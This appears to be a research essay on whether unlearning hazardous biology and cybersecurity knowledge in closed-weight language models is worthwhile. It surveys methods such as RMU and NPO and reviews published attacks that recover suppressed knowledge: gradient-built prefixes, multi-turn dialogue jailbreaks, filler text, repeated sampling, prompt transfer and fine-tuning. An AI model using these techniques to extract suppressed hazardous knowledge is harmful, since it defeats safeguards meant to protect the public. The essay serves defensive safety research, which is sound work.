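# What Unlearning That Only Suppresses Knowledge Is Worth in Closed-Weight AI Models

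## Suppression, removal and the case for suppressing anyway

Machine unlearning is the practice of making a trained machine-learning model lose something it learned. It grew out of privacy law, because people who can require a company to delete their data may also want that data's influence removed from any model the company trained on it. Researchers have since applied the idea to safety in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models learn from large amounts of text, some of it about virology or malware, and store what they learn in their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers can't simply delete a fact about a virus, because it is spread over many weights that also store other facts. Retraining the model without the offending documents would mean paying for the whole training run again.

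Post-hoc unlearning is the cheaper method. The developer trains the finished model a little further, using a loss (the number that training reduces) with two parts. One part falls as the model gets worse on a forget set, which is text on the subject it should lose. The other rises if the model changes on a retain set, which is text representing everything it should keep. If this works, the model handles poetry and Python much as before but fails to answer questions about pathogens.

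Most tests of unlearning find that the knowledge is still in the weights, only harder to reach. That is close to failure for a model that anyone can download, but a company that keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet may still benefit.

### How the two main kinds of unlearning work

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Each question has four answers, so guessing scores 25%. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Publishing the truly dangerous material would have defeated the purpose, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about its precursors, neighbours and components. They also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release. An open model called Zephyr-7B scored about the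 same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some reason to trust the proxy. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge a weapon-maker would want, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model could help make a weapon, since it may be unable to put the pieces together.

The same paper introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each fragment of text and passes on to the next layer. Before training starts, the developer draws a random direction *u* and fixes it. Write *h*(t) for the activation of the model in training on a text fragment t, and *h*₀(t) for that of the original model. Averaged over the two sets of text, the loss is

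‖*h*(t) − *c*·*u*‖² on the forget set, plus α·‖*h*(t) − *h*₀(t)‖² on the retain set,

where *c* sets the size of the disturbance and α the weight given to leaving other things alone. Training therefore drags the activations for hazardous text towards one large, meaningless vector, and the later layers can make little of it. On other text the activations stay near their old values. Li and colleagues applied the loss at a single layer and adjusted the weights of only three. The scores, in per cent, moved as follows; MMLU is a general exam across academic subjects.

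| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Other methods change the model's output probabilities rather than targeting its activations. Ordinary training raises the probability π(y|x) that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. Gradient ascent flips the sign of the loss, which lowers that probability for everything in the forget set. The flipped loss has no lower bound, so the updates continue long after the text has become unlikely, damaging the model's other abilities.

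Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is gradient ascent with updates that shrink as the forbidden text becomes less likely. Let *r* be the probability that the model in training gives to the forbidden text, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The NPO loss is (2/β)·log(1 + *r*^β), with β a positive constant. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent update multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). At the start, *r* and the multiplier are both 1, so NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. As training lowers the probability of the text, both shrink towards zero. This damages the model less than gradient ascent does. But probabilities must add up to one, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probability taken from the forbidden wording can shift to paraphrases of it.

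### Suppression and removal

A model may score low on an exam because its weights no longer hold the knowledge or because they hold it in suppressed form. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sets a "gold standard" under which restoring a capability should take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never developed it. Let *R* be the effort needed to restore the knowledge and *T* the effort needed to teach it to a model that never had it. If *R* is close to *T*, the developer has removed the knowledge, but if *R* is far below *T*, the weights still hold it and the developer has only suppressed it.

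SISA training, an older scheme, is an example of removal. The developer splits the training data into parts and saves copies of the model during training. To delete a document, the developer returns to a copy saved before the document was used and retrains from there without it. The resulting model was never trained on the document, so *R* equals *T* by construction. Shankar and colleagues judge the overhead prohibitive for large language models.

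The same survey reports evidence of suppression from an experiment by Łucki and colleagues. They cancelled certain directions in an unlearned model's activations while it ran, and its score on the WMDP biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning. They had changed no weights and taught the model nothing, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

A model's outputs alone cannot show whether knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) constructs two models that give identical outputs on both forbidden and permitted material. A single step of further training nevertheless adds more forbidden capability to one than to the other, by a factor the builder can set.

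The field's terminology is inconsistent. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "unlearning" for methods whose result is indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of output likelihood and RMU as obfuscation of internal representations, and they point out that WMDP measures only suppressed capability. Their objection seems right, but researchers now commonly use "unlearning" more loosely, to mean the procedure, whatever it achieves.

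### The inherency position

The inherency position holds that post-hoc gradient-based unlearning can only suppress knowledge, whatever its training objective. The main argument for it is about what the losses train the model to do. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) observe that gradient ascent is intuitively appealing as training in reverse, but in effect it raises the model's output error whenever forget-set material appears in the prompt. The easiest way for training to produce this behaviour is to make the topic a trigger for errors, which works only if the model can still recognise the topic. Two findings in the survey fit this account. When experimenters put a forget-set question next to a harmless one, the unlearned model failed at the harmless one too. Inside the model, forget-set material also formed its own cluster, far from comparable material the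 model had never seen, although the two should have looked alike if the model had lost the knowledge.

RMU fits the same pattern even though its loss doesn't use the model's outputs, because it scrambles activations when the text is hazardous. Li and colleagues conceded that a method changing three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". A later analysis has a blunter title, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*.

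This argument rests on the objectives people have tried, so it is not a proof. Ren and colleagues note that no theory guarantees removal in language models and that no test conclusively verifies it. Some researchers think better objectives will achieve removal. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) accepts that unlearned models are vulnerable to retraining and proposes a method meant to withstand it, and the gradient-sealing work tries to block the pathways through which a capability would return. Others intervene earlier. *DETER* (2026) suppresses a subject during pretraining, the long first phase of training, so the inherency position does not apply to it. If that position is right and post-hoc unlearning can only ever suppress knowledge, is it still worth doing?

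### What a user of a closed model can touch

The cost *R* applies to someone who holds the weights, and in a closed-weight deployment only the provider does. Everyone else reaches the model through an app or an API, a programming interface that takes in text and returns text. A user can write any prompt, send it thousands of times, reword it, translate it, or have another program search for wordings that work. Some providers also return the probabilities behind the output. Li and colleagues assume that an API attacker sees output tokens and logits (the raw scores behind those probabilities) but no internal activations. Attacks within these limits are called black-box attacks, while white-box attacks use the weights, gradients or activations. The experiment that brought the biology score back to 64.7% was white-box, so no API customer can repeat it on the provider's servers.

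Some APIs let customers fine-tune a model by uploading examples, on which the provider trains a private copy. The customer never receives the weights but has some influence over them. This could allow relearning, the return of suppressed knowledge after further training. Li and colleagues left fine-tuning after unlearning out of their threat model because a closed provider can always run the unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before serving the model. This reasoning holds only if the provider repeats the unlearning for every customer's copy.

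The second measure is *A*, the effort needed to get the knowledge out through the API. The definitions don't tie *A* to *R*, so a model that an engineer with the weights could easily restore could still make extraction quite difficult for anyone with only API access.

### Two claims for suppression behind an API

Li and colleagues made a bolder claim in 2024, presenting unlearning as a promising approach for closed providers because it would counter jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it was trained to refuse. A model that refuses still has the knowledge to answer, so a jailbreak can extract it. They argued that an unlearned model would lack that knowledge even if the jailbreak succeeded. They tested this with GCG, an automated search for a string of characters that breaks a model's refusals when added to the prompt. The search succeeded in fewer than 50 steps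 on the original Yi-34B, but on the version unlearned with RMU it was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a high-end graphics processor.

Under the inherency position, the argument as stated fails because a suppressed model still contains knowledge that an attacker could extract. The experiment is still evidence about how hard that extraction is, but the evidence is thin because it covers only one biology prompt, one cybersecurity prompt and one kind of attack. In its favour, the attack used, GCG, relies on the model's gradients, which an API user does not have.

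Shah and colleagues make a weaker claim, which fits a suppressed model much better. They write that even partial progress that "merely increases the cost of restoring the capability" would reduce risk, particularly for closed models behind an API. They acknowledge that researchers dispute whether any published method removes knowledge, but they hold that the methods do suppress some capability in practice. They give this judgement in a couple of sentences, with no experiment to support it and no estimate of how much the risk would fall. They also warn that suppression may impair beneficial uses too much for anyone to adopt it.

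The surveys disagree on when removal is needed. Ren and colleagues think suppression may often be enough in commercial products, so long as the model no longer reproduces the target knowledge "under expected usage conditions". They give the filtering of harmful knowledge as a case where controlling outputs might be enough. Legal duties to delete data may still require removal. A year later, Shankar and colleagues list the minimum defence for each kind of threat. They accept suppression for copyrighted text but require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge, meaning that the model must be equivalent to one that never had the data. They add that no method they reviewed reliably achieves this.

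Much of this disagreement depends on who is attacking. Shankar and colleagues' requirement covers adversaries up to those with full access to the weights, against whom suppression plainly fails. Without those adversaries, the case for the requirement is much weaker, though it does not disappear. The survey also holds that suppression stops casual black-box extraction but not a determined user who searches systematically for a way in. Ren and colleagues' standard fits misuse poorly, since attackers by definition depart from expected usage.

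### The argument in five premises

Shah and colleagues' claim needs several things to be true at once. Spelled out, the case for suppressing hazardous knowledge in a closed model runs like this:

1. People who reach the model only through its API cannot cheaply undo the suppression.
2. The weights stay closed, and the model stays suppressed through every later update and fine-tune.
3. A higher cost of extracting the knowledge prevents some harm that would otherwise happen.
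4. Legitimate users lose less than the prevented harm is worth.
5. Suppression adds something to the other safeguards the provider could use.

If all five hold, a provider should suppress, and it does not matter that the knowledge remains in the weights.

In practice, neither of the first two premises is much use without the other, because an attacker will choose the easiest route. Making *A* large achieves little if it is easier to steal the weights or get a fine-tuning job past the provider. Premise 3 is most plausible for casual misusers, who will put little time, money or skill into getting past a safeguard, and least plausible for a state laboratory. It also requires the knowledge to be hard to find elsewhere.

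Premise 4 can fail even if suppression works perfectly against attackers. There is no sharp line between hazardous knowledge and boundary knowledge, the harmless expertise close to it. Vaccine researchers, for example, need a good deal of virology. Li and colleagues did not run unlearning on chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. For other dual-use subjects, they suggested giving the public the suppressed model and approved users the original, an arrangement Shah and colleagues also consider. This would reduce the loss but not eliminate it, because someone has to vet the users.

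Premise 5 is the easiest to overlook. A provider can also filter hazardous documents out of its pretraining data, or run separate classifiers that monitor the traffic or the model's activations and block hazardous exchanges. Let *p*₀ be the probability of a serious misuse of the model with those other safeguards in place, *p*₁ the probability once the provider adds suppression, *H* the harm such a misuse would do, and *L* the loss to legitimate users. Suppression is worthwhile if (*p*₀ − *p*₁)·*H* is greater than *L*. Experiments like the GCG test compare a suppressed model with one that has no safeguards, but a careful provider would otherwise have deployed a model with other safeguards in place.

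## What users can recover through an API

The first premise is about *A*, the effort needed to extract suppressed knowledge through the API. In most published attacks on unlearning, the attacker has the weights, so these attacks don't show how much of the knowledge a paying customer could recover through the API.

### What takes the weights and what takes only a prompt

API users can reword or repeat a question, but they would need the model's weights to edit its activations. GCG is harder to classify because anyone can paste the string it produces into a chat window, but finding that string requires the model's gradients. If researchers optimised the string on the suppressed model itself, their result is white-box evidence. It is relevant to API users only if the string transfers, meaning that they could have found it on another model with public weights and it still worked on the provider's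 model.

Li and colleagues had reported that GCG failed against RMU. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, showed that the search was the reason for this failure. They adapted GCG to search for prefixes that would keep the model from recognising the hazardous topic, and optimised them on six biology questions. On the full biology test, these prefixes raised the score of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU from 29.9% to 53.9%, and that of a version unlearned with NPO from 29.5% to 46.0%. The original model scored 64.4%. A version trained only to refuse such questions rose from 27.9% to 49.0%, so unlearning had no clear advantage over refusal training against this attack.

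A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests how much access to the weights helps an attacker. Łucki and colleagues suspected that RMU reacts to the surface form of hazardous words, so they broke up the text of the questions at regular intervals, but this barely changed the scores. They then used the model's activations to find where in each question RMU's scrambling began, and edited the text there. On the same edited questions, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model. Both attacks changed only the prompt, but the second worked because the attackers could read the model's activations while writing it, which a closed provider doesn't allow.

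### The same models with and without the weights

In the fullest comparison, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) attacked two open models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, after using each of five methods to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. The methods were RMU, NPO, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), SimNPO and OrthoGrad. ELM trains the model to write as a novice would, by making words that signal expertise less likely. SimNPO is NPO without the comparison with the original model. OrthoGrad starts from gradient ascent and removes the part of each update that would interfere with the retain set.

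Diamant and colleagues used the adapted GCG for the white-box attack. Their black-box attacks were Crescendo, which works towards the question over several conversation turns, and the Dialogue Injection Attack (DIA). Both use other language models to write and refine the prompts. In a separate test, they put solved multiple-choice questions before the target question to see whether the examples would help recover the unlearned knowledge.

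The table gives the biology scores in per cent. "Dialogue" is the better of the two black-box attacks, "Examples" is the best of three sets of solved questions, and MMLU is the general exam without any attack.

| Model and method | Asked normally | White-box GCG | Dialogue | Examples | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | – | 70.9 | 60.1 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 25.7 | 24.7 | 40.2 |
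| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 39.1 | 53.9 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 49.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 37.1 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 53.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | – | 65.0 | 58.7 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 30.9 | 28.6 | 57.6 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 49.3 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 27.2 | 24.7 | 42.3 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 47.4 |
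| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 52.7 |

OrthoGrad on Llama-3-8B provides the strongest support for the premise. The model scored 27% when asked normally and 62% with a prefix found using gradients. The higher score was not far below the original model's, so nearly all the knowledge was still in the weights. Under both black-box attacks, the model scored about 25%. NPO and SimNPO showed the same pattern on Llama-3-8B. Diamant and colleagues concluded that models are "relatively safe without full access".

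ELM on Zephyr-7B is the exception. Crescendo raised its score from 27% to 54%, more than the white-box attack did, and DIA raised it to 46%. Solved questions from the hazardous test raised it to 40%, while solved questions from ordinary high-school and college biology raised it to 56%. A user needs no attack software or knowledge of the hazardous subject to supply those biology questions. ELM on Llama-3-8B resisted both dialogue attacks and rose only to 39% with examples, so the weakness also depends on the model.

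The pattern is similar but weaker for cybersecurity, where the original models scored only 44% and 42%, leaving little room above guessing. GCG raised the score of Llama-3-8B unlearned with OrthoGrad from 28% to 40%. The largest gain from a black-box attack was about five points, on the same model. In most other cases, black-box attacks lowered the score.

All of these figures are lower bounds on what an attacker could recover. Diamant and colleagues ran nominally the same attack as Łucki and colleagues on the public copy of Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers had released, but one team reached 36% and the other 54%. If a white-box search can fall short by that much, a result of 25% from two black-box attacks is weak evidence that no prompt would work. Other researchers had also designed both black-box attacks to overcome a model's refusals, which is a different problem from getting past scrambled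 activations.

### When 25% means a broken model

On Llama-3-8B, OrthoGrad's black-box score was 24.74% under both attacks, or 315 correct answers on the 1,273-question biology test. SimNPO scored 24.67%, or 314 correct answers, under both attacks and with all three sets of examples. The same two scores appear for RMU and NPO. With random guessing, scores would vary between runs by about 1.2 points in either direction. Scores that differ by at most one question across methods and attacks are what we would expect if the models gave the same letter to every question.

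If that is what happened, the black-box attacks left the model unable to take a multiple-choice test at all, which is different from the model suppressing its knowledge. The solved examples alone weren't too confusing for a small model, since the original models scored about the same with them as without them. Diamant and colleagues report no scores for the original models under the dialogue attacks, so those attacks may themselves have caused part of the damage.

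RMU on Llama-3-8B appears to resist attacks better than anything else in the table, but the model also lost much of its general ability. Its score on the general exam fell from 60% to 40% after the biology unlearning, and to 23%, which is no better than guessing, after the cybersecurity unlearning. The model that had undergone cybersecurity unlearning scored 27% on the cybersecurity questions, both when asked normally and under every attack, but it would presumably have resisted attempts to extract unrelated basic facts too. RMU on Zephyr-7B is much better evidence, because that model kept nearly all its general ability and still reached only 36% under the strongest attack in the study. However, Łucki and colleagues raised the same model's score to 54%.

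*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) also describes how gradient ascent can make a model's sentences incoherent, which produces scores near zero that look like successful unlearning. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO scored 26% on the biology questions however they sampled from it. The model chose a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer, more than 90% of the time when they added one, and it wrote gibberish when they removed the options.

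An attacker can't do anything with gibberish in a single exchange. But a provider can't sell a model that has lost its general ability, so that model's resistance is no evidence about models that a provider might deploy. And if a model breaks down only under certain prompts, another prompt may avoid the breakdown. For example, Llama-3-8B unlearned with OrthoGrad broke down under some prompts, but the same weights answered 62% of the questions when given the right prefix.

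### Rewording, translation and filler

The early black-box results looked alarming. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and LLMU, an older method based on gradient ascent, using prompt changes anyone could think of, such as putting solved questions first, rephrasing the question, translating it, or adding irrelevant text. The paper reported that accuracy increased by up to 1,750%.

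That increase took Llama-3-8B unlearned with LLMU from 1.0% to 17.8% on the cybersecurity questions, still below the 25% that guessing would give. Scores can fall that low only because Doshi and Stickland counted a non-answer as wrong, and these models often failed to name a letter. They had also picked the versions to attack partly for scoring under 20% on the test, so they started with models that were unusually reluctant to answer. On WMDP biology, their best tricks brought the four unlearned models to between 21% and 37%, while the originals scored 66% and 71%, so the tricks recovered some of the knowledge but not most of it.

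The results are more worrying when the models are scored only on the questions they answered. Zephyr-7B unlearned with LLMU was right 69% of the time when it gave an answer, slightly better than the original model. Its overall score was 18.5%, so it must have answered roughly a quarter of the questions. Perhaps those were the questions that looked least hazardous. Still, a user who got an answer from this model had good reason to believe it. For RMU the figure was 39%, so an answer from that model was much less reliable.

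A year later, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) repeated many of these tricks on eight methods and three families of models. It assumed an attacker who can see the model's outputs and the scores behind them, but not its internals. ELM was again the weak method. With irrelevant filler text before the question, Zephyr-7B unlearned with ELM scored 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. No other method showed a comparable gain.

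The seven other methods all held up, but not all for the same reason. RMU and two less common methods kept roughly the general ability of the original models, so Jang and colleagues count them as having struck the right balance. The other four, including TAR, which was designed to resist tampering with the weights, left the models worse at everything, and this may explain some of their robustness.

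RMU's near-chance score combines invalid answers with partial knowledge. Only 40% of its answers were in a valid format, and about 40% of those were right. Jang and colleagues scored the rest at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing. This gives a total of 31%, close to the overall score they report. ELM's answers, by contrast, were in a valid format 90% of the time but right only about 30% of the time until the filler text was added.

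It is not clear why ELM is so easy to undo. It teaches the model to write like a novice, so a run of correctly answered biology questions might cue it to write like an expert again. That would fit what Diamant and colleagues saw, but it wouldn't explain why irrelevant filler works just as well. Jang and colleagues suggest that the filler disrupts the patterns of text the suppression depends on.

Łucki and colleagues also tried simple prompts on RMU before turning to gradients. Paraphrasing, translating and supplying examples didn't help much. They took their later white-box success as proof that black-box tests are insufficient, which is right if the question is whether the knowledge is gone. The failure of the simple prompts is still a useful result for the first premise, and three teams have now found roughly the same for RMU.

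### Asking the same question many times

A language model usually draws each fragment of its answer at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Benchmarks tend to turn off this random sampling and take the most likely fragment every time. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that this hides leaks. A suppressed fact may begin with a fragment the model now rarely produces, but once that fragment appears by chance, the rest of the fact becomes very likely.

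To measure this they score each of *k* answers from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten fact it gives away. Their measure is the expected value of the highest score,

leak@*k* = E[max(*S*₁, …, *S*ₖ)].

They tried it on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Because a model can't have learned these facts elsewhere, researchers can compare an unlearned model with one never trained on them. For a model unlearned with NPO, the measure rose from 21% with one sample to 75% with 128. That rise alone doesn't show that unlearning failed, since the model never trained on the facts also rose, from 17% to 62%, presumably because 128 guesses at someone's field or birthplace will often include the right one. The original model went from 29% to 89%.

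The never-taught model serves as a baseline. With one sample, the NPO model's lead over that baseline was about a third of the original model's lead, and with 128 samples it was nearly half. Repeated sampling therefore recovered some suppressed knowledge, but far less than the raw figures suggest.

Top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, was the setting that mattered most. With a low top-p, leakage on TOFU hardly grew with the number of samples. A provider could fix top-p at a low value on its own servers, though this would make answers less varied. Users could still get different answers by changing the prompt.

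LUNAR, a newer method, steers the activations for forgotten material towards those that produce "I don't know". In a test with Llama-2-7B and synthetic legal contracts, the unlearned model answered correctly about 5% of the time when given one attempt per question. With sixteen attempts, it gave at least one correct answer to about 30% of the questions.

Sixteen attempts at each question produce at least one right answer for 30% of the questions. If every question had the same 5% chance of a right answer on each attempt, that figure would be 56%, so the right answers are concentrated on some questions. The average across all questions is 0.8 right answers in sixteen attempts, but within the 30% it is two or three. For the other 70%, all sixteen attempts are wrong or empty. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which group a question is in.

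Users can recover an answer most easily when the model's failures are easy to recognise. If thirteen attempts end in "I don't know" and three give the same name, that name is probably right. If the thirteen are confident but all different, the three that agree still stand out. But if the model tends to repeat one particular wrong answer, choosing the most common answer will give the wrong one. A method that makes the model refuse is therefore less secure than one that makes it give plausible wrong answers, although honest users would surely prefer refusals.

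The user's other option is to test the answers. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *c* the effort of asking once, and *v* the effort of testing one answer. Someone who keeps going until an answer passes the test needs an average effort of (*c* + *v*)/*p*, which at 5% means twenty questions and twenty tests. For a piece of attack code, a test may mean running it and seeing what happens, so twenty tests are only a nuisance. For a laboratory procedure, each test could take weeks and use up materials. If the user can test only the finished product, many more attempts are needed. With *n* steps that each have an independent chance *p* of being right, the expected number of complete attempts is 1/*p*ⁿ, or 8,000 for three steps at 5%. Real steps won't be independent, but repeated sampling still seems a much bigger threat to the suppression of cybersecurity knowledge than to that of biology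 knowledge.

Measures such as leak@*k* take the highest score among the sampled answers, so they leave out the difficulty of recognising the best one. That is reasonable for private data or copyrighted text, where the harm is done once the passage appears. It is less reasonable for hazardous knowledge, because someone has to act on the answer to cause harm.

The same problem affects the highest black-box figures for WMDP. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to write prompts, kept those that worked best, and had that model improve them over up to five rounds. It tested this attack on 100 biology questions against versions of Llama-3-8B unlearned with six different methods. Asked normally, the models got 21% to 32% right. The attack succeeded on 31% to 93% of the questions, depending on the unlearning method, with 60% for NPO and 33% for SimNPO. Sampling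 a thousand times without improving the prompt succeeded on 24% to 66%.

The search is black-box in that it never uses the weights, but the attacking model receives the correct answer and, on these questions, the probability that the target gives to each option. A real attacker would have no use for a search that requires the answer. The search also counts as successful if any one of about 4,220 prompts works. With four options per question, a model that lacks the knowledge but changes its answers easily in response to prompts would score well. Rybak and colleagues include no model that was never taught the material in the WMDP comparison, so there is no baseline to subtract, whereas there was one for leak@*k*. Diamant and colleagues had dropped a similar automated attack from their own study because the attacking model kept including clues in its prompts.

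REBEL's results on TOFU are harder to dismiss because TOFU requires the model to produce the fact in its own words. The attack's success rate rose from 2% to 60% against SimNPO and from 0.25% to 16.5% against RMU. Here too, the attacking model knew the answers, so I think these figures are evidence that some prompts can bring out the knowledge, but give little indication of how hard it would be for an outsider to find those prompts.

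A user who sends many queries can also learn what a provider has suppressed. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who sees only generated text, which they describe as the normal condition for commercial APIs. They searched for questions that set off unusual refusals in models unlearned with NPO, LUNAR and DPO, a preference-training method. On synthetic benchmarks they identified every forgotten person or company and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten questions, with far fewer queries than an exhaustive search. They recovered no answers, but a question about a medical or legal secret can be damaging by itself. With hazardous biology the broad subject is no secret, but a detailed list of what experts thought worth suppressing might help someone who doesn't know where to start.

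### Picking a letter and giving useful help

Nearly all the WMDP evidence consists of multiple-choice answers. A person planning harm wants explanations, corrections and a procedure that works, and a multiple-choice score can overstate or understate a model's ability to provide them.

Multiple-choice accuracy can understate how much hazardous knowledge users can recover. Reisizadeh and colleagues point out that a model may choose the wrong option and still reveal such knowledge in its explanation, so they also asked for free-text answers and had another language model judge them. With RMU, these answers revealed almost nothing under conservative sampling, but clearly more when sampling was less conservative.

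The white-box score can also overstate what attackers can recover. The exam is multiple choice, and recognising the right answer is easier than producing it. Łucki and colleagues looked at what the RMU model wrote under 24 of their adversarial prefixes. They could fairly easily find a prefix that made the model fluent again, but its fluent answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the best exam scores did not always restore readable text. So a white-box score of 54% doesn't mean the attackers had an assistant that was right 54% of the time.

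The second error seems to matter more for the first premise. An attacker who restores some of the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions has not necessarily made it a usable adviser, and the experiments here test short questions with known answers, not long projects. Suppression therefore deserves somewhat more credit than the exam scores alone would justify. The evidence for this is thin, though, because a test of long projects might equally show that recovering facts one at a time makes the model helpful enough.

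### Prompts built on another model

If prompts built with gradients transfer from open models to closed ones, the white-box column of the table becomes relevant to API users. They could apply a published unlearning method to an open model, use its gradients to find prompts that undo the suppression, and then try those prompts on the closed model.

The direct evidence comes from one experiment by Łucki and colleagues. They edited biology questions using Zephyr-7B's activations, then gave the edited questions to other models. On Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model that RMU's developers had also unlearned, accuracy improved by up to 29%. Versions of Zephyr-7B trained with NPO and with refusals also revealed more knowledge than they had with the unedited questions, although the edits targeted RMU.

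Transfer happens, but these tests favored the attacker. The Mixtral model came from the same developers and the same unlearning method, and the other two shared Zephyr-7B's original weights. An attacker facing a commercial model would know neither the method nor the forget set, and would be working from a much weaker model. However, Diamant and colleagues note that the original GCG produced strings that worked across several models trained to refuse, so transfer to a commercial model is plausible. A provider could make transfer harder by not using a published method unchanged.

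### How far the first premise holds

Most methods keep suppressed knowledge from a user who types in a question, rewords it a few times and gives up. An exception is ELM on Zephyr-7B, where ordinary exam questions or a paragraph of filler bring back most of the knowledge. A provider could find such a weakness in an afternoon, before release, so it is a reason to test a method but only a weak reason to reject suppression in general.

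RMU has the best record against prompts alone. The dialogue attacks, solved examples and rewordings all left it near 30%, and the model otherwise still works. NPO and its relatives resist the same prompts, but several of those models were visibly damaged, and REBEL's 60% against NPO suggests that a persistent search can recover some of the knowledge. If an attacker has thousands of queries and an easy way to check answers, as in parts of cybersecurity, I doubt the premise holds for any of these methods except by luck.

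Prompts built with gradients defeat almost every unlearning method, including RMU when attackers adapt the search to it. API users can't compute gradients on a closed model, so they would have to build the prompts on another model and hope they transfer. One experiment on related models isn't enough to show whether they do.

The largest uncertainty is scale. Apart from Mixtral, these models have eight billion parameters or fewer, and commercial models are far more capable. Greater capability could make suppressed knowledge easier to recover through prompting. Łucki and colleagues considered disguising a question so that the model would have to decode it before answering, but gave up the idea because Zephyr-7B lacked the skill. A stronger model might manage it, and might also make better use of context and worked examples.

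## How suppressed knowledge returns when weights change or leak

The second premise is that the weights stay closed and the knowledge stays suppressed. Prompts can't change a model's weights, but customers may fine-tune the model, and the provider may train it further or compress it to make it cheaper to run. A thief could also copy the weights, or the provider could publish them.

### Fine-tuning on school mathematics

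In August 2026, one researcher ran a small, unreviewed experiment on six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The developers had used a different method on each version to unlearn hazardous biology. The researcher fine-tuned all six on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions. The table gives each version's score on those questions, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning.

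| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. IDK-AP trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. ILU (invariant LLM unlearning) is an addition meant to make unlearning survive fine-tuning.

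RMU resisted prompts best, but here the RMU model regained about 92% of what it had lost. Its general exam score fell slightly, so it had not simply become better at exams. The GradDiff model probably had become better at them, since its general score rose from the level of guessing to 55%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues had already found much the same in a peer-reviewed study, *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025). They trained unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on six harmless tasks, including GSM8K, sorting news articles by topic and judging the sentiment of film reviews. The RMU model's score on hazardous biology rose from 32% to an average of 58%, with almost no difference between tasks. The original model scored about 63% after the same training. The NPO model's score rose less, from 48% to 53%, but NPO had suppressed much less to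 begin with.

Very little fine-tuning can restore suppressed knowledge. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, and its score rose to 61.6%, close to the original model's 64.4%. The NPO version reached 52.7% with the same ten examples. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples undid every unlearning method they tested.

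These scores may overstate how useful the restored models are. In the August experiment, the researcher also removed the direction in which unlearning had shifted the models' activations, which raised RMU's score from 28% to 54%. The researcher then read the explanations for a sample of answers that had changed. Only 40% of the explanations with RMU, and 47% with RMU plus ILU, gave sound reasoning for the correct option. The others contradicted the chosen letter, didn't support it or made no sense. However, even when a model had been right both before and after the direction was removed, only 60 to 63% of its explanations were sound, so unlearning had probably damaged its reasoning more generally. A smaller check after the mathematics training found a similar pattern. The samples were small, and a customer who kept training might repair the reasoning too.

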